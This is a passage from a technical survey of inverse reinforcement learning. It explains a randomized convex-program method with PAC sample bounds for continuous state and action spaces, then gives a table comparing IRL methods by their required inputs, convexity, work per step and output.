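With continuous states and actions, the optimality condition becomes infinitely many inequalities. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) keeps the problem convex by imposing only a random sample of these inequalities.

They write the problem with a cost c(x, a) to be minimised, and make both c and the value function u weighted sums of chosen functions. The full program finds the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which

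c(x, a) + γE[u(x′)] − u(x) ≥ −ε for every state x and action a,

where x′ is the next state, and for which the expert's expected total cost exceeds the average of u over the starting states by at most ε. If ε is zero, the expert is optimal. To exclude constant costs, they also require the integral of the left-hand side over all states and actions to equal 1. The randomised version draws N pairs (x, a) and imposes the inequality only at those, which leaves a finite linear program.

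A random sample can stand in for infinitely many constraints because the program has few unknowns. Their test problem has 13: nine weights for the cost, three for the value function, and ε. At most 13 of the sampled constraints determine the solution, so after N samples, the chance that the solution violates the next constraint drawn is at most 13/(N + 1) on average. By their more exact formula, about 2,400 samples give 99% confidence that the solution violates at most 1% of all the constraints.

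A rare violation could still be large. To rule this out, Kamoutsi and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the chosen functions change gradually. A large violation at one point then implies violations throughout a ball around it, and a big enough sample would probably include a point in that ball. In the test problem, state and action each range from −10 to 10. Limiting violations to 1% of the constraints guarantees only that every violation lies within about 2.8 of a point where the constraint holds. Reducing that distance to 0.1 would take about 1.9 million samples.

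Their theorem combines these two steps to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated cost satisfies all the constraints to within the program's ε plus a chosen tolerance. The expert's total cost under the estimate then exceeds the lowest achievable by at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times that sum. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 101, so a useful guarantee needs a very small tolerance. The theorem does not guarantee that the estimated cost is close to the true one.

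The number of samples grows exponentially with the combined dimension of states and actions. Halving the tolerance requires roughly four times as many samples in two dimensions and 256 times as many in eight. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small and medium-sized problems. A second theorem covers an observer who has only recorded trajectories and a simulator. For a fixed set of functions, the required number of trajectories grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, regardless of dimension.

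The experiments used only a system with one state variable, one action variable and a quadratic cost, and each was repeated 1,000 times. The estimates met the guarantee with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. This is encouraging, but exponential growth with dimension would hardly show in a two-dimensional problem.

### The methods side by side

The timings in this section come from different machines, tasks and stopping rules, so the table compares the methods by the kind of computation they require. "Planning" means solving an MDP for a candidate reward.

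| Method | Required inputs | Mistakes and unobserved states | Convex? | Work per step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | Dynamics, complete policy | No mistakes; gaps only outside a closed set of observed states | Yes | One linear system | MAP reward |
| Ng and Russell's linear program | Dynamics, complete policy | Neither | Yes | One linear system | Reward with large gaps and few nonzero entries |
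| Qiao and Beling's GPIRL | Dynamics among observed states, ranked actions, state features | Both, but it ignores what happens in unobserved states | Yes, with fixed kernel and noise parameters | One Newton step | MAP reward and predictions for new states |
| Min-max IRL | Dynamics, complete trajectories | Both | Yes | Softened planning | One reward |
| Choi and Kim's gradient method | Dynamics, observed choices | Both | Not in general | Planning, unless a stored policy fits | One reward, possibly a local optimum |
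| PolicyWalk | Dynamics, observed choices | Both | Not needed for sampling | Planning when the best policy changes | Posterior samples |
| ValueWalk | Dynamics or recorded transitions, observed choices | Both | Not needed for sampling | Rewards computed from Q, and a gradient | Posterior samples |
| Q-based variational IRL | Dynamics or recorded transitions, observed choices | Both | No | One gradient step | Approximate Gaussian posterior |
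| Parallel Gibbs sampling | Dynamics, state features, trajectories from several experts | Both | Not needed for sampling | Softened planning for each proposed reward | Groups of trajectories, with sampled rewards for each |
| Randomised convex program | Dynamics and policy, or trajectories and a simulator | Small shortfalls; gaps allowed | Yes | One linear system | One cost function, with a bound on the expert's shortfall |
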